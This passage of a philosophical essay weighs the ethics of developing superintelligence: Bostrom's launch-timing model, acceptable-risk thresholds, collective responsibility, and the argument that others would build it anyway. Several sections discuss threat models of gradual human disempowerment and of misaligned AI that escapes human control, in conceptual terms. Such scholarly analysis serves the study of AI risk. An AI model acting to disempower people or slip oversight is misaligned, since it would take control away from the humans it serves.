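The longest waits come when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. At 2 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes only one percentage point of risk, which isn't enough to make up for the people who would die in the meantime. At 90 percent a year, researchers remove nearly all of the risk within two years, so the wait is short. At rates in between, each year of research is worth waiting for, but reducing the risk takes a long time. Even then, the model can justify a launch that most people would find appalling, such as one with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone when progress is 5 percent a year.

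Bostrom then adjusts the model. Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, because the centuries that a successful launch would add are worth less. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait. Risk-averse people should also wait longer. Few of us would toss a coin to either double our remaining years or die immediately, even though the gamble gives the same number of years on average as refusing.

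His practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a further model in which safety research progresses at a varying rate. Before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have that system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. It may therefore be best to reach the capability quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying the system widely.

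He also considers safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its real risk. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but not at telling tolerable ones from bad ones. A system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would pass three tests in a row 73 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance would do so 51 percent of the time. The results are still useful, and he thinks developers should commit to a policy of adjusting their plans to the results, not to a launch date.

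This is sensible advice for someone who can be sure of stopping. But a company that hurries towards the capability and then cannot pause will have given up years of safety research for nothing. Bostrom says that the leading developer's advantage is a few months, which leaves little time for a pause, and that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on them.

He also worries that a pause could go wrong, and lists fourteen ways it might. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, move research to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, which would make progress more sudden when research resumed. Partly for these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

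### What the 1,400 years assume

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from the extra centuries of life, which depend on civilisation surviving as well as on good medicine. If there were a 1 percent chance each year after a successful launch that some new disaster would kill everyone, life expectancy would be about 93 years, not 1,400, and the limit in the simple model would fall to 57 percent. Bostrom would reply that a superintelligence could also protect people from disasters. Perhaps it could, but this is a further assumption.

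People would also have to share the medicine. If only a tenth of them received it and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Any risk below 77 percent would then be acceptable under the model, but nine-tenths of humanity would be taking that risk without living any longer.

Bostrom's model also treats the worst outcome as a quick death for everyone. Some of his critics think permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines is at least as likely, and many people would rather die than live like that. If such outcomes are possible, a failed launch can be worse than death, and the benefits will justify less risk.

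Superintelligence is also not the only possible route to a longer life. Bostrom agrees that if we became confident other research would slow the decline of old age by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait as long as fifty years before launching superintelligence. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although the case for hurrying depends heavily on that likelihood. In reply to critics, he has said that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but that progress so far has been slow. That is true, but weaker AI might speed it up, and people would then get some of the benefit without the risk of launching superintelligence.

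### The old and the young

The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. Suppose a woman can expect to live ten more years and her great-grandson can expect seventy. For simplicity, assume that each has a constant chance of dying every year. If the risk today is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, then by the timing formula, the best launch date is today for her and about seventeen years from now for him. She would have less than a one in five chance of living that long, but an immediate launch would give him an even chance of losing nearly his whole life.

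Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time left and the poor have less to lose. But the fact that some people have little to lose is an odd reason for risking the lives of people who have a lot to lose.

A natural reply for the great-grandson is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much beyond it adds little. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives. But the great-grandson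 can agree that more life would be good for his great-grandmother and still object that she has already had eighty years when he has had ten.

### A good gamble and a right to gamble

Even if a launch were a good bet for everyone alive, that wouldn't automatically entitle anyone to make it for them. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which Häggström thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery makes this omission easy to miss, because a heart patient risks only his own life. If an operation would either cure or kill a whole ward, the surgeon would need the patients' consent as well as evidence that it raised their average life expectancy.

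Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences assumed in the model. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 he would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he would probably find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He may be confused about his own interests, but risking his life on that theory would be an extreme form of paternalism.

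One of Bostrom's footnotes allows the risk to mean the expected fraction of humanity that would die, which creates another problem. Under the simple model, killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost anyone would call that an atrocity. Bostrom has answered that killing people may be different from allowing technology to progress, and that the survivors and the dead would have very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns average life expectancy, so anyone who relies on them has already accepted that a gamble can be wrong even if it raises everyone's life expectancy.

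Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. The accusation seems only half fair. Bostrom's subtitle restricts the paper to "existing people", and he has said that he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complicated ethics. But he does end with practical advice, which readers are likely to remember better than the restriction.

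### The people who would come later

Most importantly, the restriction leaves out everyone who has not been born. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's well-known comparison of peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills 100 percent. Parfit thought the difference between the two catastrophes was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller one, because the surviving 1 percent could have rebuilt civilisation and had descendants for a very long time.

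Torres distinguishes between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because people suffer and lose years of life as it happens, so it would not be bad at all if humanity ended because everyone freely decided not to have children. On a further-loss view such as Parfit's, it would also be bad that no people existed afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord adds that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can base their actions on right and wrong. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten.

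On Torres's equivalence view, killing eight billion people would still be the worst crime in history. The choice between the two views therefore makes little difference to whether a company may risk extinction for a better product, but an enormous difference to how long we should wait for superintelligence. If humanity could flourish for another billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of flourishing, and would justify a delay of almost that length. Bostrom came to much the same conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which he now summarises as saying that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

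So Bostrom's earlier argument can support waiting for millions of years and his later one can support launching tomorrow, largely because he counts different people in each. Neither conclusion is easy to accept by itself. Following the earlier argument would let everyone now alive die waiting for a cure, while following the later one would risk humanity's entire future for this generation's chance of a longer life.

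Most people care about later generations to some extent, and even a little concern for them can justify a later launch. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the person-affecting model is after about nine years. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about twenty-two years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 percent to 16 percent.

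### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If we count future people, even very small risks can look intolerable. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if we count only people now alive, but 10 billion if we use what he calls Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future humans on Earth. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This follows from the same estimate, because a hundred-millionth of 10¹⁶ is 100 million.

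The sums can get much larger. Torres reports an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ people, most of them digital minds in vast computers. If that is right, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10²⁸ lives, and even crossing the street would need an enormous benefit to justify it if it carried that risk.

The engineer with the coding assistant can't rule out a 10⁻³⁰ chance that her release will end the world, or a similar chance that it will save the world, perhaps by helping a safety researcher find an error in time. If she multiplies both chances by 10⁵⁸, her decision will depend on which is larger, and she has no way to tell.

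She might decide to ignore any probability below some limit, say one in a million. This would let her cross the street, but it would also let her ignore a risk above the limit by dividing it into smaller ones. If a release had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the company could split it into twenty updates with a one in two million chance each and ignore every one, although the total danger would be the same. Such a limit therefore has to apply to a whole course of conduct, and people can disagree about where one ends and another begins.

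Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 deaths very seriously but is not prepared to say that such a calculation is enough to forbid an act. He has also come to regard the distant future as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since the possible death of everyone alive is reason enough to act. That seems right for the industry as a whole, because leading developers and researchers talk about risks of 10 or 25 percent, which are alarming even without counting 10⁵⁸ future people. The dispute over such calculations matters much more to the engineer, whose own contribution to the risk may be very small.

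### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, introduced the term "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023) for the amount of risk a person would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explains that his own is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says it might be as high as 2 percent.

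Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. When they pressed him, he separately estimated a chance of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. The two figures match by coincidence. He later said in *On being wrong about AI* that he had reached the estimate by taking the geometric mean of what his most worried friends would consider sane, about 50 percent, and what his other friends would, about 0.1 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but he was joking about the method's rigour. He added that the estimate covered only the classic story of a machine that pursues some pointless goal at our expense, and that he thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely.

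A person's estimate of the risk is separate from the parameter, which is the highest risk they would accept. Someone could think the risk was 1 percent and refuse to accept more than one in a million, or think it was 30 percent and be willing to take it. Aaronson thought AI was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. If he was right, the benefits would include reducing other dangers, which would make accepting a 2 percent risk easier to defend.

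Accepting such a risk merely for the sake of knowledge is much harder to defend. A 2 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and most of the people at risk have never asked for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The reference to Faust is apt because he staked his soul for knowledge, but misleading because he put only his own soul at risk.

### One release after another

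Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of their competitors. After a few dozen releases, he says, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 51 percent after 35 releases (1 − 0.98³⁵) and 87 percent after 100.

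The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He agrees with Aaronson that a world where nobody ever tried to create AI would be depressing. But he argues that if we try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a handful of people may die in accidents while everyone else enjoys the successes. If we try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, we have one chance in 1,024 of surviving.

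However, the risks of successive releases may not be independent. Perhaps there is a 2 percent chance that every sufficiently capable system built with present methods is deadly, and a 98 percent chance that none is. If all 35 releases were capable enough, the total risk would still be only 2 percent, because surviving one release would show that the rest were safe. At the other extreme, if each release were dangerous only in circumstances where all the others were harmless, the risks would add up to 70 percent. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Companies can learn from earlier failures, which makes later releases safer, but later systems are also more capable, so surviving the weaker ones may show very little about whether the stronger ones are safe.

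This is a good objection to 51 percent as a forecast, but it does not make the rule acceptable. Suppose a company reconsiders the evidence before each release, including the fact that everyone has survived so far, and finds every time that the next release still carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over 35 releases is then 51 percent whether or not the risks have a common cause, because each 2 percent estimate already accounts for any connection between them.

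Anyone willing to accept a 2 percent risk should therefore treat it as a limit on the combined risk of all releases. If 35 releases shared it equally, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent. The limit would also have to cover every company's releases, because one firm could stay within 2 percent over its whole history while the industry as a whole exceeded it many times over.

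## Harm that many people cause together

An engineer can say that most of the risk comes from other people at her company, just as a company can say that most of it comes from the rest of its industry. Taxpayers can make a similar argument. Klosko imagines a citizen called Greene who owes a few thousand dollars to a government that spends more than a trillion. Nobody would miss the money if he kept it, and he could spend it on his family. But every other taxpayer could reason the same way.

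*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) describes what it calls the inefficacy argument. According to this argument, when things will get worse if enough people act in a certain way, but no single act will make a difference, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain. If the argument is sound, thousands of people could bring about a catastrophe without any of them doing anything wrong.

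### Losing control without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control little by little, even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without people. In the economy, AI could change this in roughly four steps:

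1. A firm replaces some of its staff with AI, and its competitors have to do the same or lose business.
2. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which makes the next replacement easier.
3. Firms that check every decision an AI system makes are slower than firms that don't, so managers hand over decisions as well as tasks.
4. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

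In the mild version, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little influence over what the economy produces. In the severe version, they can't afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Governments could drift away from their citizens' interests in a similar way. A state funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that taxes their wages, and much the same would be true of a state funded by AI profits. Soldiers and police officers limit a government's power by sometimes refusing orders, but machines in their place might not refuse. In culture, a creed that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after they are gone.

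People might hope to use the state to repair the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

Gradual loss of control can happen without anyone wanting it, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional. A manager wants lower costs, a minister wants to keep up with a rival country, and a lonely man wants a companion who never loses patience. The engineer's customers may already be part of an early stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are faster, but the assistants have distorted the values of the people in them, important work may drift away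 from what people want.

Handing over work doesn't necessarily mean losing control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a sharper objection, that the most convincing accounts of disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people want, or end with power concentrated among a few humans. This is a good objection to the claim that obedient machines could disempower everyone, since somebody would presumably still be giving them orders. That would be little comfort to the people who lost power, but it matters to the question of intention, because the few who ended up in charge might well have meant to take power.

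Owners of trustworthy AI could also ask it where automation was leading, but this would help less than it seems. A firm that learned that automation was disempowering everyone would still lose business if it alone stopped automating.

### Small failures before a large one

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system destroying humanity in pursuit of some goal. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

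Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Fake recordings have made people unsure what to believe, criminals can hack into household refrigerators, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, which leads to riots, and people who trust no source of news can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

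The attackers intend harm, but they can do so much of it only because many other people have unintentionally made society fragile. Responsibility would therefore extend to the people who made the refrigerators, whereas for a decisive catastrophe it might fall mainly on the people who built one system.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, so her case for a global disaster is stronger than her case for a permanent one.

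Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for leaving out resistance. In each, one change reinforces the next while people mostly look on. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths, which would make a uniform global decline less likely.

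This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats present trends as a forecast. But it offers limited reassurance, because the machine-breakers achieved little that lasted, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make revolts easier to suppress. Jedlička also thinks that expecting a singularity could itself cause serious social conflict. A developer who relies on public resistance to prevent a disaster is leaving it to other people to stop her.

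### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known example of a harm with no obvious wrongdoer. A thousand torturers each have one victim, who is attached to a machine. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but the victim ends up in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

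Almost everyone thinks the torturers are still acting wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The same explanation covers two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. The man would have died even if only one of them had fired, but together they killed him.

To decide which acts belong to the set, Parfit counts only those of the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This excludes a bystander who sneezed as the two gunmen fired, even though the man would also have lived if all three had acted differently. For cases like the torturers', Parfit also requires that each person knows what such acts will do together and believes that enough other people will perform them.

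These limits weaken the case against the engineer with the coding assistant. If fifty executives and investors could have prevented a catastrophe by acting differently, the smallest group that could have prevented it may not include her. Unlike the torturers, she also doesn't know that the combined result will be harmful. We could extend Parfit's principle to acts that together impose an unjustified risk, but we would still have to decide which of the many people in the industry belonged to the group.

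### The threshold argument

Kagan (2011) thinks consequentialists can condemn the individual act without appealing to sets of acts. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but every twenty-fifth sale makes him order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many people have bought before her has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) generalizes the arithmetic to a one in N chance of causing N deaths, which is one expected death.

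Kagan thinks the torturers' case works in the same way. If the victim reports no pain at first and agony at the end, his report must change at some point. Nefsky objects that Kagan dismisses the difficulty too quickly. Pain may be vague, as baldness is. A man who loses enough hairs will be bald, but no particular hair makes the difference. Similarly, perhaps no particular button makes the pain worse.

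This objection matters less for AI, where the harm is often an added risk. A release that raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion still raises it, even though nobody will perceive the difference.

Budolfson (2018) raises a more serious problem in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Shops throw food away, wholesalers keep spare stock, and small changes in sales are hard to distinguish from normal variation. A customer's chance of changing an order may therefore be far below one in 25. If it is one in 2,500, her purchase causes a hundredth of an expected death, and a consequentialist might think her dinner was worth it. The arithmetic in the threshold argument is correct, but someone still has to show how large the chance is.

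AI research has similar slack. If the engineer's assistant saves a laboratory an afternoon, the next model might start training sooner if the chips it needs are already there, but not if the laboratory has to wait for them until March.

### An average share of 8,000 deaths

Suppose that 10,000 researchers together add one percentage point to the chance that 8 billion people die. That adds 80 million expected deaths, an average of 8,000 per researcher. A single researcher who resigned would not necessarily prevent 8,000 expected deaths.

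But the 8,000 is only the total divided by the number of researchers. A researcher's marginal effect is what would change if she stopped and everyone else carried on, and this depends on how their contributions combine:

| How the added risk depends on the number of researchers | Average share | Expected deaths avoided if one stops |
|---|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to the number | 8,000 | 8,000 |
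| It grows with the square root of the number | 8,000 | about 4,000 |
| It grows with the square of the number | 8,000 | about 16,000 |
| 9,000 researchers are enough to create all of it | 8,000 | 0 |
| There is none unless all 10,000 take part | 8,000 | 80 million |

In the last case, the marginal effects add up to 800 billion expected deaths, a hundred times the number of people at risk. Marginal effects therefore can't be shares of the total.

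Parfit makes the same point with an imagined rescue. Four people standing on a platform will provide enough weight to raise a hundred trapped miners in a lift. If only four people can go, each one's share is 25 lives, but all hundred miners will die if any of the four stays away. A rescuer should therefore go even if he could save fifty other people somewhere else. If four people are already on the platform, a fifth would save nobody by joining them, although dividing the miners equally would credit him with twenty.

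A researcher's main effect may also be on timing. If a project takes 10,000 people ten years and their work simply adds up, having one fewer person delays it by about nine hours. Whether that delay saves lives depends on how fast the risk is falling and how many people die in the meantime, as in Bostrom's calculations.

When deciding whether to resign, the researcher should therefore consider her marginal effect, which also depends on whether the company would replace her. The average share is more useful for dividing costs. If the industry owes the public a billion dollars' worth of safety research, $100,000 per researcher is a reasonable first guess, though hardly anyone would expect a junior researcher to pay as much as a chief executive.

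### A Sunday drive

In "It's Not My Fault" (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether climate change makes it wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car just for fun. He goes through a long list of moral principles and finds none he can defend that would show the drive to be wrong. He argues that climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and that his drive alone would not cause it. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood from heavy rain.

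Sinnott-Armstrong contrasts this with a murder in which five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, when three would be enough. A sixth person who joins them makes no difference to the outcome either, but he counts the sixth person's push as a cause of the harm because that person intends the harm and because most people don't do such things.

This is probably the best defence for someone who moves toward a singularity without intending it, since the lack of intention is part of what distinguishes the driver from the murderer. But the defence also depends on the act being ordinary. Hundreds of millions of people drive, while comparatively few develop the most capable AI systems, so each developer's average share of any harm is larger. The defence therefore fits someone who uses a chatbot to edit a letter much better than it fits the people who built the chatbot.

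Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks individuals should press their governments to deal with climate change, even if they enjoy their Sunday drives in the meantime. A researcher who borrows his argument should likewise support effective regulation of AI, which could put her in conflict with an employer that lobbies against it.

### Taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person can share responsibility for a harm without making a difference to it. He holds that we are accountable for what others do when we intentionally participate in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. His main example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the absence of one crew would have changed very little, but each airman intended to do his part in the raid.

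This intention is easy to have because it only involves meaning to contribute to something a group is doing, and doesn't require wanting the harm. A navigator who hated the raid and hoped the civilians had fled still took part in it.

The engineer's usual defence is therefore much weaker on Kutz's account. She may not intend a catastrophe, but she does intend to do her part in what her company is doing. Much then depends on how we describe the company's work. If it sells software for finding bugs, and AI researchers happen to buy it, she no more takes part in building superintelligence than a baker who sells bread to soldiers takes part in their war. But if the company has announced that it is building an automated AI researcher, the staff on that project knowingly take part in it, whatever outcome they privately hope for.

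Kutz has more difficulty with harms that involve no joint project. Drivers are not working together to warm the planet, nor are the manager, the minister and the lonely man working together to disempower humanity. He suggests that they can still be accountable because they take part in a shared way of life. This argument is less convincing, because almost everyone takes part in a way of life and few people choose it.

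### The problem of many hands

Even people who plainly share a project can be hard to hold responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He thought it was a mistake simply to blame whoever was at the top, since that person may not have known what was happening. He also opposed blaming the organisation as a whole, because that either treats a clerk like a minister or leaves nobody in particular to blame. Thompson would judge each person separately, asking whether she contributed by what she did or failed to do, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

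A person's contribution to a harm is hard to establish if the harm would have happened without her. In a chapter of Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand discuss three people who each pour a chemical into a lake, unaware of one another. Two doses are enough to poison the lake, so each person can say that his own dose made no difference. If blame required making a difference in the actual circumstances, nobody would be to blame for the poisoning.

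Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker condition, that the person's act would make a difference in at least one possible scenario. Each polluter meets it, because his dose would have been decisive if one of the others hadn't added theirs. But they admit the condition may be too weak. In AI almost everyone would meet it, including the electrician who wired the data centre. The condition may stop people from automatically excusing themselves because many others contributed, but it can't show how much blame each person deserves.

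### Blame for the past and responsibility for the future

Placani and Broadhead distinguish who should avoid a danger from who is responsible if nobody does. These can be different people. If a man pushes a child into a canal and runs away, he is to blame, but a swimmer standing on the bank ought to pull her out.

Van de Poel and Sand define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that something happens. We can assign it to someone only if she knows a workable way to make that thing happen, and can monitor the process and step in when it goes wrong. For example, the director of a bus company should see to it that drivers are competent and vehicles are safe. If a terrorist attacks one of the buses, she may still have done everything her responsibility required.

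People can also take on responsibility for things they don't yet control. A woman worried about traffic in her neighbourhood can't install traffic lights herself, but she can organise her neighbours or run for the city council. Taking on such responsibility is usually admirable but not obligatory. Van de Poel and Sand think it can become obligatory, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person is uniquely able to deal with it, and how she is connected to it.

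If AI development ended badly, the engineer would deserve little blame for the total harm, but she might deserve some for choosing to ignore a danger she knew her product added to. She can't be held responsible for making the industry safe, because she has no way to do it. But she knows better than almost anyone how much her assistant speeds up AI research, so it would be reasonable to expect her to measure the effect, report it to her managers and support colleagues who want limits on the product.

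Her company decides whether to release the assistant and to whom, so it can deserve blame for foreseeable effects that no single employee controlled. It can also restrict the assistant, watch how customers use it and withdraw it, so it clearly has a forward-looking responsibility too. To meet it, the company should make a particular person answerable for each check. If five departments each assume that another has tested the assistant, the company has failed, even though every employee may have an excuse.

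Funders influence what gets built by choosing what to pay for. An investor who threatened to withdraw her money unless the company released its product before testing was finished would share the blame for the result. Large investors can also make future funding conditional on safety work. A teacher whose pension fund owns a tiny fraction of the company is much more like the Sunday driver.

The state may have done less than the others to cause the danger, although it can be to blame for subsidising a race or ignoring warnings. Its forward-looking responsibility is larger, because it can impose rules on every company in its territory at once, including those that would lose business if they acted alone. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central controls like those on nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what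 they find. The state should probably not put this off, because it may find it much harder to refuse AI companies anything once they pay most of its taxes.

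## The argument that someone else will do it

People who build AI while calling it dangerous often say that if they stopped, someone else would build it. This defence doesn't depend on intention. A developer who never wanted a singularity can use it, and so can one who has looked forward to it since childhood. In full, it runs:

1. If we do not build it, others will.
2. So our stopping would prevent nothing.
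3. We would build it more safely than they would.
4. So we may continue, and perhaps we should.

If stopping really would prevent nothing, that might be enough to make it permissible for a company to continue. To argue that it has a duty to continue, the company would also have to claim that it is safer than its rivals.

### From Vinge to the AI companies

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation, he argued, brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

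Vinge's argument is a good reason to think that a country banning AI alone would fall behind. It doesn't show what would happen if all the frightened governments banned it together. They might cheat, but he would need a further argument to show that they would. He added that "we are the initiators", much as something small can set off an avalanche, and that people are free to set the conditions in which a singularity begins.

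According to Häggström, Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, similarly said that people find deep things in science because it was possible to find them. This is too strong as a claim about history. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, so cloning a person is probably possible, but as far as anyone knows nobody has done it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for its rivals, and most countries later joined a treaty against them. However, the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme.

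These cases show that people can hold a technology back, but neither technology was expected to be nearly as profitable as AI is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that profit steers the development of new technologies. He argues that regulation changes what is profitable, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

The claim that others will build superintelligence is also more plausible over decades than over months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people develop it on widely available hardware. But a company that stopped this year might still delay it, which would give safety researchers more time to work.

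People who act on this argument can help make it true, as the histories of the AI companies show. In Häggström's summary, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then of xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new founder could truthfully say that others were already building superintelligence, and each added another company that the next founder could cite.

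### George the chemist

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has a doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological weapons. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would push the research faster.

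A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objected that this reasoning, even if it is right about the consequences, treats what George does and what he fails to stop someone else from doing as the same kind of thing. He also objected that it would require George to set aside convictions he has built his life around just because a more zealous man would otherwise take the job.

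Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to this argument. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he discussed scientists who develop weapons, and governments that sell arms, because others would do so anyway. He thought people often overlook side effects, such as the encouragement one refusal gives to others. But he was suspicious of refusals meant only to keep one's own hands clean. His example was Solzhenitsyn's resolution to let the lie come into the world, but not through him.

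Glover seems right that if more people will die because the zealot has the job, George needs a better reason to refuse it than not wanting to take part. But George's case is unusually simple, because the older chemist knows who will take the job and how that person will behave. In practice, whoever tells a researcher that somebody else will take the job is often trying to recruit them.

### What replaceability subtracts

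Suppose a weapons chemist's work would cause 100 deaths and his replacement's work would cause 95. Taking the job then adds five deaths, or 5 percent of the harm he does. If the replacement would cause 120 deaths, taking the job saves 20 lives, which is roughly how the older chemist sees George's choice.

It may not be certain that a replacement will turn up. If q is the chance that one does, and f is the fraction of the original harm that he would do, then the difference the first chemist makes is

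1 − qf

of the harm. If f is 95 percent and q is 80 percent, the difference is 24 percent, nearly five times what it would be if the replacement were certain. It also matters what the replacement would otherwise have done. If he would have been developing vaccines, the first chemist's refusal costs the world some vaccines. If he would have been making weapons down the road, it costs much less.

Five percent of a very large harm can still be far too much. The worried engineer thought that her release would cause 400 deaths on average. If a rival's product would otherwise do 95 percent as much harm, her release adds 20 deaths on average, which is a lot to weigh against a promotion. If a company adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, 5 percent of the expected deaths is still 4 million.

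A company that discounts the harm it causes by what its rivals would have caused anyway must discount its benefits in the same way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers. These two outcomes rest on different assumptions about whether others would build it. If somebody else would, they would probably find many of the same cures, and if nobody else would, stopping would prevent the harm.

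Making a smaller difference probably does not make an act less wrong, either. Suppose a gang pays a man to kill a witness and has a second killer ready for the next day in case he refuses. The first man shortens the witness's life by only a day, but a court would still convict him of murder. She has a right not to be killed by him, whatever the second man would do. By contrast, a driver who delivers ordinary glassware to George's laboratory violates nobody's rights, and if another driver would deliver it tomorrow, it is hard to see what refusing would achieve.

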